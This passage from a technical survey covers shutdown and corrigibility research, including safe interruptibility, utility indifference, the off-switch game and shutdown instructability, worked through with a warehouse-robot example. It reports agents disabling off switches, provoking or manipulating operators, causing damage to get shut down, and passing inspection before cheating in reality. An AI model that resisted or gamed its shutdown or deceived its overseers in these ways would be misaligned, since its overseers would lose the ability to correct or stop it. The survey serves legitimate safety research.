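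An AI whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into turning it off. "Shutdown-Seeking AI" argues that this wouldn't do much harm, because the only result would be that the AI shut down and people had to start again with another one. The paper treats the lost work as a safety tax, and suggests using shutdown-seeking AIs mainly to test the development process before building AIs with other goals.

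Other commenters replied that the AI may have no reason to stop at a threat, because if causing a disaster is easier than finishing the task, causing one is the quickest way to be turned off. In the warehouse, suppose that the reward in Off is 2 and that the robot can no longer press its own switch but can ram a shelf, which gives no reward and makes the operator press the switch at once. Ramming the shelf is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and working on is worth 14.74, so the robot rams the shelf. If the operator refuses to press the switch after a collision, the robot gains nothing from ramming, but then the operator can't use the switch when it is most needed.

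One defender of the proposal answered that any agent whose goals depend on human behaviour may resort to threats, and that people should commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The critic replied that an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staples factory risks being turned off, which would stop it from making staples. But an operator who responds to a threat by turning off a shutdown-seeking AI gives it what it wants.

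Goldstein and Robinson mention a possible solution in a footnote, with two buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown. The AI seeks the happy shutdown and avoids the sad one, so people can threaten it with the sad one if it misbehaves. Suppose that in the warehouse the happy off state gives a reward of 2, the sad one gives 0, and the operator answers every collision with the sad switch. Ramming a shelf is then worth nothing, and the robot keeps working. But if the robot can disconnect the sad switch in one step and then ram a shelf, the operator can stop it only with the happy switch. That plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2, again more than the 14.74 from continuing to work.

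## Stop signals from outside: interrupts and overridden actions

The warehouse robot can disconnect a switch only because its model includes an action for doing so. In some formalisms, a machine cannot block a stop signal, either because the environment alone determines when the signal arrives or because the signal interrupts whatever the machine is doing.

### Inputs that a machine cannot block

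Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, model systems whose components run concurrently and keep reacting to their environment. Each component has output and internal actions, which it performs by itself, and input actions, whose timing depends only on the environment. Every state must have a transition for every input action, a property called input-enabledness. When one component performs an output, every component that has that action as an input takes part in the same step.

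In CSP, by contrast, a robot that shares the event *press* with the operator can refuse it by never offering it, and the operator's process then waits. Lynch and Tuttle don't let an automaton refuse an input. If an input that ought not to occur does occur, they either allow the automaton to do anything afterwards or require it to reply with an error message. The first option is risky for shutdown, because if the specification treats a press in mid-aisle as improper, a robot that ignores the press still meets the specification.

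An accepted input may also have no effect. One of Lynch and Tuttle's examples is a candy machine that accepts every push of its two buttons, records which one the customer pushed last, and never dispenses anything. The warehouse robot's Disabled state is similar, since a press there leads back to Disabled. If we let presses in Off lead back to Off, the original robot is input-enabled but still fails non-refusal. To pass, it would need a *press* transition from every state to Off.

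Even then, the guarantee covers only the components in the model. Suppose the cable is a separate component that takes *press* as an input and sends *stop* to the robot as an output. Because the robot is input-enabled, it can't block *stop*. But if the robot has an output *cut* that the cable takes as an input, the cable can't block *cut* for the same reason. Once severed, the cable never performs *stop* again, so the operator can no longer use it to stop the robot.

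### The interrupt operator in CSP

CSP has an operator for a stop that can come at any moment. The process P △ Q behaves like P, except that Q can take over at any time. *Reactive Designs of Interrupts in Circus Time* (2013) calls P the interruptible process and Q the interrupting process. It also describes a simpler version, called a catastrophe, in which one particular event triggers the takeover and that event may not appear in P. We can write the warehouse robot this way as

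ROBOT △ (press → STOP)

Since *press* does not appear in ROBOT, nothing the robot does can hold it up.

Ballenghien, Taha and Wolff (2025) define the interrupt operator for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. They found that the definition in a textbook by Bill Roscoe breaks a condition that every CSP process must meet, apparently because it does not handle the termination event ✓. Under the corrected definition in *Theory Interrupt*, as long as P is not ready to terminate, P △ Q can refuse an event only if both P and the starting state of Q can refuse it. If Q is press → STOP, it cannot refuse *press* at its start, so P △ Q cannot refuse it either. But if P is ready to terminate, P △ Q may terminate without waiting for a press.

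The position of the brackets therefore matters. Suppose the robot moves boxes and then cleans the floor:

(WORK △ (press → STOP)) ; CLEAN

(WORK ; CLEAN) △ (press → STOP)

In the first version, the switch works only until WORK terminates, so the operator cannot stop the robot while it is cleaning. In the second, the switch works throughout. If we replaced STOP with SKIP in the first version, pressing the switch would count as successful termination and start the cleaning.

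Input-enabled automata and the interrupt operator both assume that the agent cannot refuse the signal, and forcible events in supervisory control involve the same kind of assumption. Verification will show that the robot cannot block the button press, but only because the modeller chose a notation in which it can't. To find out whether a real robot could block it, an engineer has to examine the cable, the relay and everything else the notation leaves out.

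### Overriding the agent's action

A robot that cannot block a press of its stop button may still learn to avoid situations in which people press it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example, also set in a warehouse, of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot has more reason to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

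Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that it looks as if the robot had decided to act differently. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal or when the robot is about to drive off a cliff.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ picks the actions during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the edge.
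- The sequence θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how likely an interruption is at each time t.

If π is the robot's own policy, called the base policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h is

θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Safe interruptibility requires that a robot learning from a history that contains interruptions should eventually act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Suppose that interruptions stop for good at time t and the robot follows its base policy from then on. We compare its expected discounted reward with that of the best possible policy from the same point. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the gap between these rewards tends to zero. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to tend to zero.

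### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the entry for the action just taken towards a target. If the robot received reward r and is now in state s′, the targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′
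- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next

To see the difference, suppose that a press in Working replaces the robot's action for one step with *wait*, which gives no reward and leaves the robot where it is. Presses still have no effect in Disabled, but we add an action, *reconnect*, that returns the robot from Disabled to Working. We also assume that the operator presses on 20% of steps, because one-step pauses on 10% of steps would reduce the robot's reward too little to justify disconnecting the switch.

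A robot that always chooses *work* in Working then earns 0.8 per step on average, so being in Working is worth 8. Sarsa's estimates include the effect of future interruptions, so while the robot behaves this way, its value for *work* is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Its value for *disable* is still 9, so the robot learns to disconnect its switch. With Q-learning, a forced pause affects only the entry for *wait*, and that entry is correct because waiting earns nothing for a step. The value for *work* stays at 10, because the Q-learning target always uses the value of the best next action, as if the robot were free to choose it, so this robot leaves the switch connected.

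Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. Safe Sarsa computes its target using a next action drawn from the base policy, even if an interruption makes the robot do something else. It therefore also values *work* at 10.

The result depends on treating the press as an override. In the original model, a press during *work* leads to Off, so Q-learning includes Off among the outcomes of *work*. With a reward of 0 in Off, the learned value of *disable* is 9. The value of *work* is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 8.29, because the robot has a 90% chance of still running at the next step, when it can disconnect the switch. (The earlier figure of 5.26 was for a robot that never disconnects it.) The robot therefore disconnects the switch at once.

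Safe interruptibility also doesn't rule out disconnecting the switch for other reasons. Suppose the robot works faster without its switch and earns 1.2 per step in Disabled. *Disable* is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 10 for *work*, so a Q-learning robot disconnects the switch. The robot still satisfies the definition, because disconnecting the switch is the best policy for a robot that nobody interrupts.

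### A limit on how reliable the button can be

The condition that the robot try everything infinitely often limits how fast θₜ can rise. A learning robot usually picks a random action with some small probability ε, which shrinks over time. If the operator tries to interrupt it at every step, it explores only when the interruption fails. On its nth visit to a state, a robot with m actions may therefore try a given action with probability of only about ε(1 − θ)/m.

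Orseau and Armstrong shrink both ε and 1 − θ in proportion to 1/√n, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ grows without limit, which ensures that the robot tries the action infinitely often. If 1 − θ shrank in proportion to 1/n instead, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the robot might stop trying the action. Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule that depends only on time, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

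θ is part of the agent and determines how likely a press of the button is to take effect. As Orseau and Armstrong stress, it is not the chance that a person presses the button. With c′ = 1, the first schedule makes a press in a given state 99% reliable after 10,000 visits to that state. The second makes a press 93% reliable at the millionth step, and 99% reliable only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. On either schedule, the button fails most often early in training, when interruptions are likely to be needed most.

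A designer can avoid this by finishing training and then adding a fully reliable override. The theorem is meant for robots that keep learning while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θₜ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### Being off without an off state

This approach needs no off state, because turning the robot off means making it follow a policy of standing still. A robot stopped in the aisle is still in the aisle in the model, so it can resume from there. The designer doesn't have to choose a reward for being off, and can use the same mechanism to make the robot back away from a cliff or do a job it never learned.

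However, "off" in AG EF off and AG (off → AG off) now has nothing to refer to, since the same state can occur with or without an interruption. We could add a latch that records the press, but the robot would then have to try every action infinitely often in the latched states too, so the override would have to keep failing there. We cannot use an absorbing Off state, because the theorem for Q-learning assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other.

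Holding the button down also doesn't stop the robot permanently, because interruptions are drawn independently at each step. If θ stays at 0.99, the robot has only a 37% chance of standing still for 100 consecutive steps. Under both of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, θ rises so slowly that a robot whose button is held down forever will, with probability 1, act on its own infinitely often. These lapses allow it to keep exploring.

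### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested the theory on small neural networks in 2017. In its off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An interrupted agent is stuck and keeps losing points until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. Going over the button that disables interruptions adds only a few steps, so an agent that maximises its reward takes that detour.

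The researchers scored safety with a second function hidden from the agent. It equals the agent's reward in uninterrupted episodes, so an agent loses points for taking the detour but not for being stopped. They describe this function as an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, which can fail if the agent has advance information about whether it will be interrupted.

They trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does. Rainbow is based on Q-learning and is off-policy, so it can learn about the best policy while following another. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's results predict.

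Rainbow behaved this way only after a small change to the code. When an interruption replaced the agent's choice, *left*, with *up*, the program had to record *up* as the action taken. Otherwise Rainbow would have learned to associate *left* with getting stuck. The researchers also turned off learning from several steps at once, a common enhancement, because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy.

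### Modified-action MDPs

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms turned out to be the wrong one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, published in 2021, adds a function to an MDP that gives the probability that each action is actually taken, given the state and the agent's entire policy. This modified-action MDP can describe interruptions, damaged motors, safety constraints, and a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

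An agent can get round such modifications in two ways. It can move to states where they restrict it less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it can change the policy itself so that it does not trigger them, for instance by looking harmless under inspection. Whether an algorithm learns to do either depends on the equations that its solution satisfies:

- Q-learning ignores modifications and converges to the best policy for an environment without them. So does Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa and is on-policy.
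- Ordinary Sarsa, here called Empirical Sarsa, anticipates modifications at later steps but ignores their effect on the current one. It may therefore avoid states in which it expects an override, but has no incentive to disguise its policy.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They can learn to get round modifications in both ways.

The paper tests these predictions in a task with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which adds 1 to the reward in either case. If the agent ends up in reality, the supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor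 aborts the task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
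| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and always completing the task honestly would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. The paper compares this to a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates until it is in a position to stop. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but the paper argues that they are preferable because they reveal the flaw in the reward function to the supervisor.

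In the off-switch environment, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The outcome was reversed in a second environment, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of its choices and make the goal hard to reach. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they evaluated it as though their later choices would not be replaced.

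An algorithm that ignores overrides thus also ignores damage to itself. A designer can get the right behaviour in both environments by treating interruptions as overrides and drunkenness as part of the environment's transitions, but must know beforehand which changes the agent should learn about.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The 2017 networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the 2021 experiments used even smaller environments. Shutdown tests now use language models, which developers usually train with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. An additional experiment in the 2021 paper tested one of them, REINFORCE, which behaved unlike all the other algorithms. The paper left the explanation to future work.

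### Several learners

When several agents interact, one that is never interrupted can still learn to prevent interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, despite a small penalty. Adam is then too afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road, although his controls still work.

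Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a policy with the best one, but with several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often while θ rises to 1. The probability of each possible update must also not depend on θ, given the current value tables, state and action.

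Q-learning meets this condition if each agent observes everyone's actions and keeps a value for every combination of them. With ten robots that have four actions each, a robot stores more than a million values for every state, instead of the four it would store if it recorded only its own actions.

Agents that record only their own actions do not meet the condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent also prefers 1, it plays 0 only when exploring without interruption, with probability (1 − θ)ε/2. With ε = 0.2, the first agent's chance of a point for playing 0 falls from 10% without interruptions to 1% at θ = 0.9. It learns that 0 is a bad choice, although matching on 0 earns the same point as matching on 1.

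The solution is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the agents discarded every step that led to a certain state, they would treat that state as unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their method avoids this problem, because in their model an interruption can depend on the state before a step but not on the step's outcome. Interruptions may still influence which stable pattern of behaviour the agents settle into, if more than one is possible.

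### Planning around interruptions

The main objection to safe interruptibility is that it works only for agents that ignore true information about interruptions. An agent that knows how often people will interrupt it, and what it will lose as a result, can plan around the interruptions. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, says that an agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions", but an agent that can work out the consequences in advance does not need to learn them from experience.

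Orseau and Armstrong prove the point with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can get a reward of 1 again, but an interruption there forces it to take an action with no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. The best policy for an agent that takes interruptions into account is therefore to stay in the first state, where it is never interrupted, and this policy is not safely interruptible.

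"Safely Interruptible Agents" argues that even a very capable agent can be kept from learning about interruptions. Its example is an idealised agent that, like AIXI, no computer can run. The agent searches a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has observed, with occasional stretches of random exploration. This version explores more often than the original design, so it still gets enough uninterrupted exploration to rule out wrong environments when θₜ rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Here θₜ is the probability that an interruption signal takes effect. The paper proves that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. It can learn its environment perfectly without learning about the interruptions, because they are modelled as changes to the agent's behaviour and not as part of the environment.

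This separation is hard to maintain in practice. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out, in discussing self-modification, that a real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the world. The warehouse robot could observe its switch, cable and operator. If it includes them in its model of the environment, it can predict that pressing the switch will make it stand still, and it will then assign a value of 8.2 to continuing to work with the switch connected and 9 to *disable*.

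Another reply is that designers can choose which facts an agent disregards. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* emphasises that many learning algorithms do not maximise reward when something modifies their actions, and suggests using this to make agents easier to control. But designers also select agents by results. If they train many Q-learning robots with different settings and keep the one that gets the most reward while people are interrupting it, they are running a simple evolution strategy, which favours any robot that happens to disconnect its switch.

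For an agent that does plan ahead, changing the rewards may be better. Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong with an earlier proposal to give an agent compensatory rewards that remove the bias from an interruption. If the warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for every step on which a press makes it wait, *work* is worth 10 even to a robot that knows exactly how often the operator will press, so it has no reason to disconnect the switch. But if the robot receives more for waiting than for moving boxes, it has a reason to provoke the operator into pressing.

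## Shutdown as an instruction the agent carries out

An instruction only informs the agent that someone wants it to stop, and stopping is then one of the agent's own actions, whereas an override changes what the agent does regardless of what it has chosen. The small machine with the states On, Asked and Off models shutdown as an instruction. It fails non-refusal because it can ignore a request, and changing its rewards does not remove that option. Researchers who use this encoding therefore study the agent's policy, looking for goals that give the agent a reason to comply and no reason to keep the operator from asking.

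### Two actions with a button between them

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible agent must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and it must stay correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. They doubt that a designer can make an agent corrigible by adding penalties for deception to an ordinary goal, because the agent would still gain from finding a kind of deception that the penalties miss. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster because it burns the bread.

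Their model of shutdown has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁. It then makes an observation, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button. Finally, it takes a second action a₂. The programmers have two utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Uₙ describes normal operation and may contain mistakes, and Uₛ rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five criteria:

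1. If someone presses the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. The agent has a reason to make sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues Uₙ.

The simplest combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if someone does. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a utility of 10 from a shift without a press, and c from stopping after a press, which is more than it would get from carrying on. At the start of the shift, the robot has three options. It can leave the switch alone, in which case the operator presses it with probability 0.2. It can disconnect the switch, which takes time and lowers its utility by 1. Or it can drive badly to provoke the operator, which raises the probability of a press to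 0.8 but lowers its utility by 1 if no press follows.

| Value of stopping (c) | Leave it alone | Disconnect | Provoke | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 1.8 | disconnect |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 | leave it alone |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 17.8 | provoke |

The robot disconnects the switch if c is below 5 and provokes the operator if c is above about 10.3. Soares and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can give up reward to make a press less likely, it will do so when c is low enough, and if it can give up reward to make a press more likely, it will do so when c is high enough. Setting c to 10, the most the robot can get without a press, removes both incentives here, but c, like a fixed reward in Off, has to be adjusted when the value of working changes. If the shift becomes worth 20 and c stays at 10, the robot disconnects the switch.

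### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference avoids this by calculating a separate payment for each first action. Let vₙ(a₁) be the expected value of Uₙ if the agent takes a₁ and nobody presses the button, and let vₛ(a₁) be the expected value of Uₛ if it takes a₁ and someone does. After a press, the agent receives Uₛ plus a correction:

f(a₁) = vₙ(a₁) − vₛ(a₁)

The correction does not depend on the second action, so after a press the agent still chooses whatever Uₛ ranks highest, which is to shut down. If p is the probability of a press after a₁, the expected value of U before the press is

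(1 − p) vₙ(a₁) + p (vₛ(a₁) + vₙ(a₁) − vₛ(a₁)) = vₙ(a₁)

The agent's expected value no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. For the warehouse robot, leaving the switch alone is now worth 10, and disconnecting it or provoking the operator is worth 9. If the shift becomes worth 20, all three values rise by 10 and the robot still leaves the switch alone.

Unfortunately, vₛ also cancels out. Suppose the relay that cuts the robot's motors after a press is loose, and tightening it takes time worth 0.01. If the relay stays loose, the robot will fail to stop when asked, which Uₛ counts as −1,000. The correction for leaving it loose is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the robot gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press, the same as without one. Tightening the relay gives it 9.99 in both cases, so it leaves the relay loose. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so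 however little that time is worth and however large the penalty. The fourth criterion fails for the same reason, since the agent won't give up any utility to make a subagent obedient.

Such an agent also behaves as though nobody will press the button, because vₙ covers only the cases without a press. The robot accepts a bet that wins one box if the operator does not press the button and loses a thousand boxes if the operator does.

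In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent arranges its own shutdown. Uₙ is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so vₙ is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people press the button for it. It also has a reason to remove anything that would lead people to press the button after good news.

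Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. Carey and Everitt analyse one such method, Jessica Taylor's causal indifference. The agent evaluates its plan by Uₙ as if someone had fixed the signal at "carry on", then evaluates the same plan by Uₛ as if someone had fixed it at "stop". It adds the two results, ignoring its own influence on the signal. With the signal fixed at "carry on", the coin lands tails half the time whether or not the arm exists, so the agent gains nothing by building it. With the signal fixed at "stop", a loose relay lowers Uₛ by 1,000, so the agent tightens it. Carey and Everitt point out that the method still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

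### A veto as information

An indifferent agent neither gains nor loses when its off switch is pressed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can gain from being switched off, because it tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is, and the human's decision gives it information. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

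Suppose the act is worth +10 or −6 to the human with equal chance, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human vetoes the act when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The difference of 3 is the expected loss that the veto prevents. The paper proves that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. It compares this result to a standard theorem on the value of information, which states that a free observation never makes a decision worse on average.

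If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5(1 − e) − 3e = 5 − 8e. The more confident the robot is that the act is good, the less error it tolerates:

| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Wait | The robot gains by waiting if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 − 8e | e is below 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 − 9.6e | e is below 6.25% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

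A robot that is already certain what the human wants learns nothing from a veto. The paper gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of a human who should not have an off switch.

In the paper's own model of error, the human is less likely to make larger mistakes than smaller ones. The human allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. For an act with an even chance of being worth +10 or −6, acting without waiting for the human has an expected worth of 2. Waiting is worth 3.71 if β is 5, so the robot waits, but only 1.84 if β is 20, so the robot bypasses the human.

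A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the act is good 90% of the time and the human errs 20% of the time, but the designer makes the robot believe the act is equally likely to be good or bad. The robot waits, because it values waiting at 3.4 and acting at 2. In fact waiting is worth 7.08 and acting 8.4, so deferring loses 1.32 on average. The paper finds that the loss grows as the robot gets more acts to choose from.

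The robot's reason to wait also depends on the human being its only source of information. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4.2. If the robot could instead disable the switch, learn the act's value from a perfect test and then decide, it would get 5. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty protects people only from mistakes the designers allowed for. If designers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, and may study people to find out. If people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, it would still resist, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

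Waiting can also stop being the robot's best choice when the robot and the human have different information. Suppose the act is worth +6 or −10 with equal chance, and only the robot's sensor shows which. A human who goes by the average of −2 vetoes every proposal, so a robot whose sensor shows +6 gets 0 by waiting and 6 by acting. But if the human knows that the robot proposes the act only when the sensor shows +6, the human can infer its value from the proposal and safely allow it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports Garber and colleagues' finding that, because waiting conveys information in this way, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait.

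### Request, decision and shutdown as separate events

In the off-switch game, a veto stops a waiting robot automatically. Carey and Everitt's causal model makes obedience a separate decision, with five events in a chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

In this model, D₁ is the agent's first decision, H is the human's request, D₂ is the agent's decision about whether to obey, S is the shutdown and U is the human's utility. One example is a chatbot whose developers have trained it to keep people talking. At D₁ it can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, and at D₂ it can respond to a request by opening a new chat window. The model can also let H influence S directly, to represent a human who unplugs the agent.

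Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if someone intervened to make the request, shutdown would certainly follow.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue. They may also request it when it is not needed.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

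Together these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and by the caution condition that value is 0 or more.

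The word "intervened" in the definition of obedience means that the condition covers what would happen if somebody pressed the switch, even if nobody does. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which requires only that the agent never ignores a request that people actually make. A robot that hides its switch and would ignore any press meets the weak version, because nobody ever presses the switch, but it fails the full one. Caution rules out another kind of evasion. A robot that always keeps a heavy pallet raised over a walkway could be obedient, but a vigilant operator would have no reason to turn it off if that would drop the pallet on someone.

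These conditions are more lenient than the non-refusal test about which actions the agent has, because they, like Gunter and colleagues' test, apply to its policy. They are stricter about information, because a robot can keep the operator from pressing the switch by concealing a fault, even if it never touches the cable. Vigilance also depends on the human, so the same policy can be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with a distracted one.

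An agent could instead work out when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not anyone does. In their example, a chatbot can meet this definition by manipulating the user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then doing the opposite of what they ask. This policy serves the user's original preferences, but if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, its expected utility is −1, while shutting down would give 0.

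Carey and Everitt test whether the human is in control by considering changes in the human's values. A policy is non-obstructive if it remains at least as good as shutdown when the human's values change and their requests change accordingly. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. To prove that both conditions are necessary, they construct, for any lapse in obedience or vigilance, a utility function that gives the lapse an arbitrarily large penalty.

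Building such an agent is harder than defining one. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions, but two of the conditions refer to the human's true utility. If designers could specify that utility, they could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as keeping the human informed by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, and encouraging caution by penalising irreversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1.

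### Ranking several rewards

Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria. Nayebi models the agent in a partially observable MDP, where it acts on its beliefs about a state it cannot see directly. The action OFF leads to a null state that gives zero reward forever. The action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Some states that people consider catastrophic give positive rewards.

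The proof compares the values of these actions. OFF is worth 0, so the agent refuses it whenever carrying on is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than anything else the agent could do. If the warehouse robot could replace its reward of 1 per step with 3, rewiring would be worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, compared with 10 for moving boxes forever. Nayebi adds that the agent will enter a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a reward half the size of the constant. This seems mistaken as long as REWIRE is available, because rewiring immediately gives twice the reward.

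The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Utility indifference works by rewarding the agent for stopping, which the theorem excludes by assuming that the reward for OFF is zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a model in which the agent can be rewarded for being off and cannot rewrite its rewards.

Nayebi's alternative is to keep five rewards separate and give the more important ones much larger weights. In order of priority, they are:

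1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. Usefulness: the ordinary reward for the task, which must lie between −B and B.

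If B is 10 and the impact penalty is always 0 or −1, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits gets at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10, even if it lies, has a high impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval gets at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. Replacing an unapproved act with waiting is therefore always an improvement. This replacement is the main step of the proof, and Nayebi repeats it for lies and for high-impact messages. The task reward then affects only the choice among the remaining options. Because the margins are positive, small errors in learned versions of the rewards lead to a small probability of failure.

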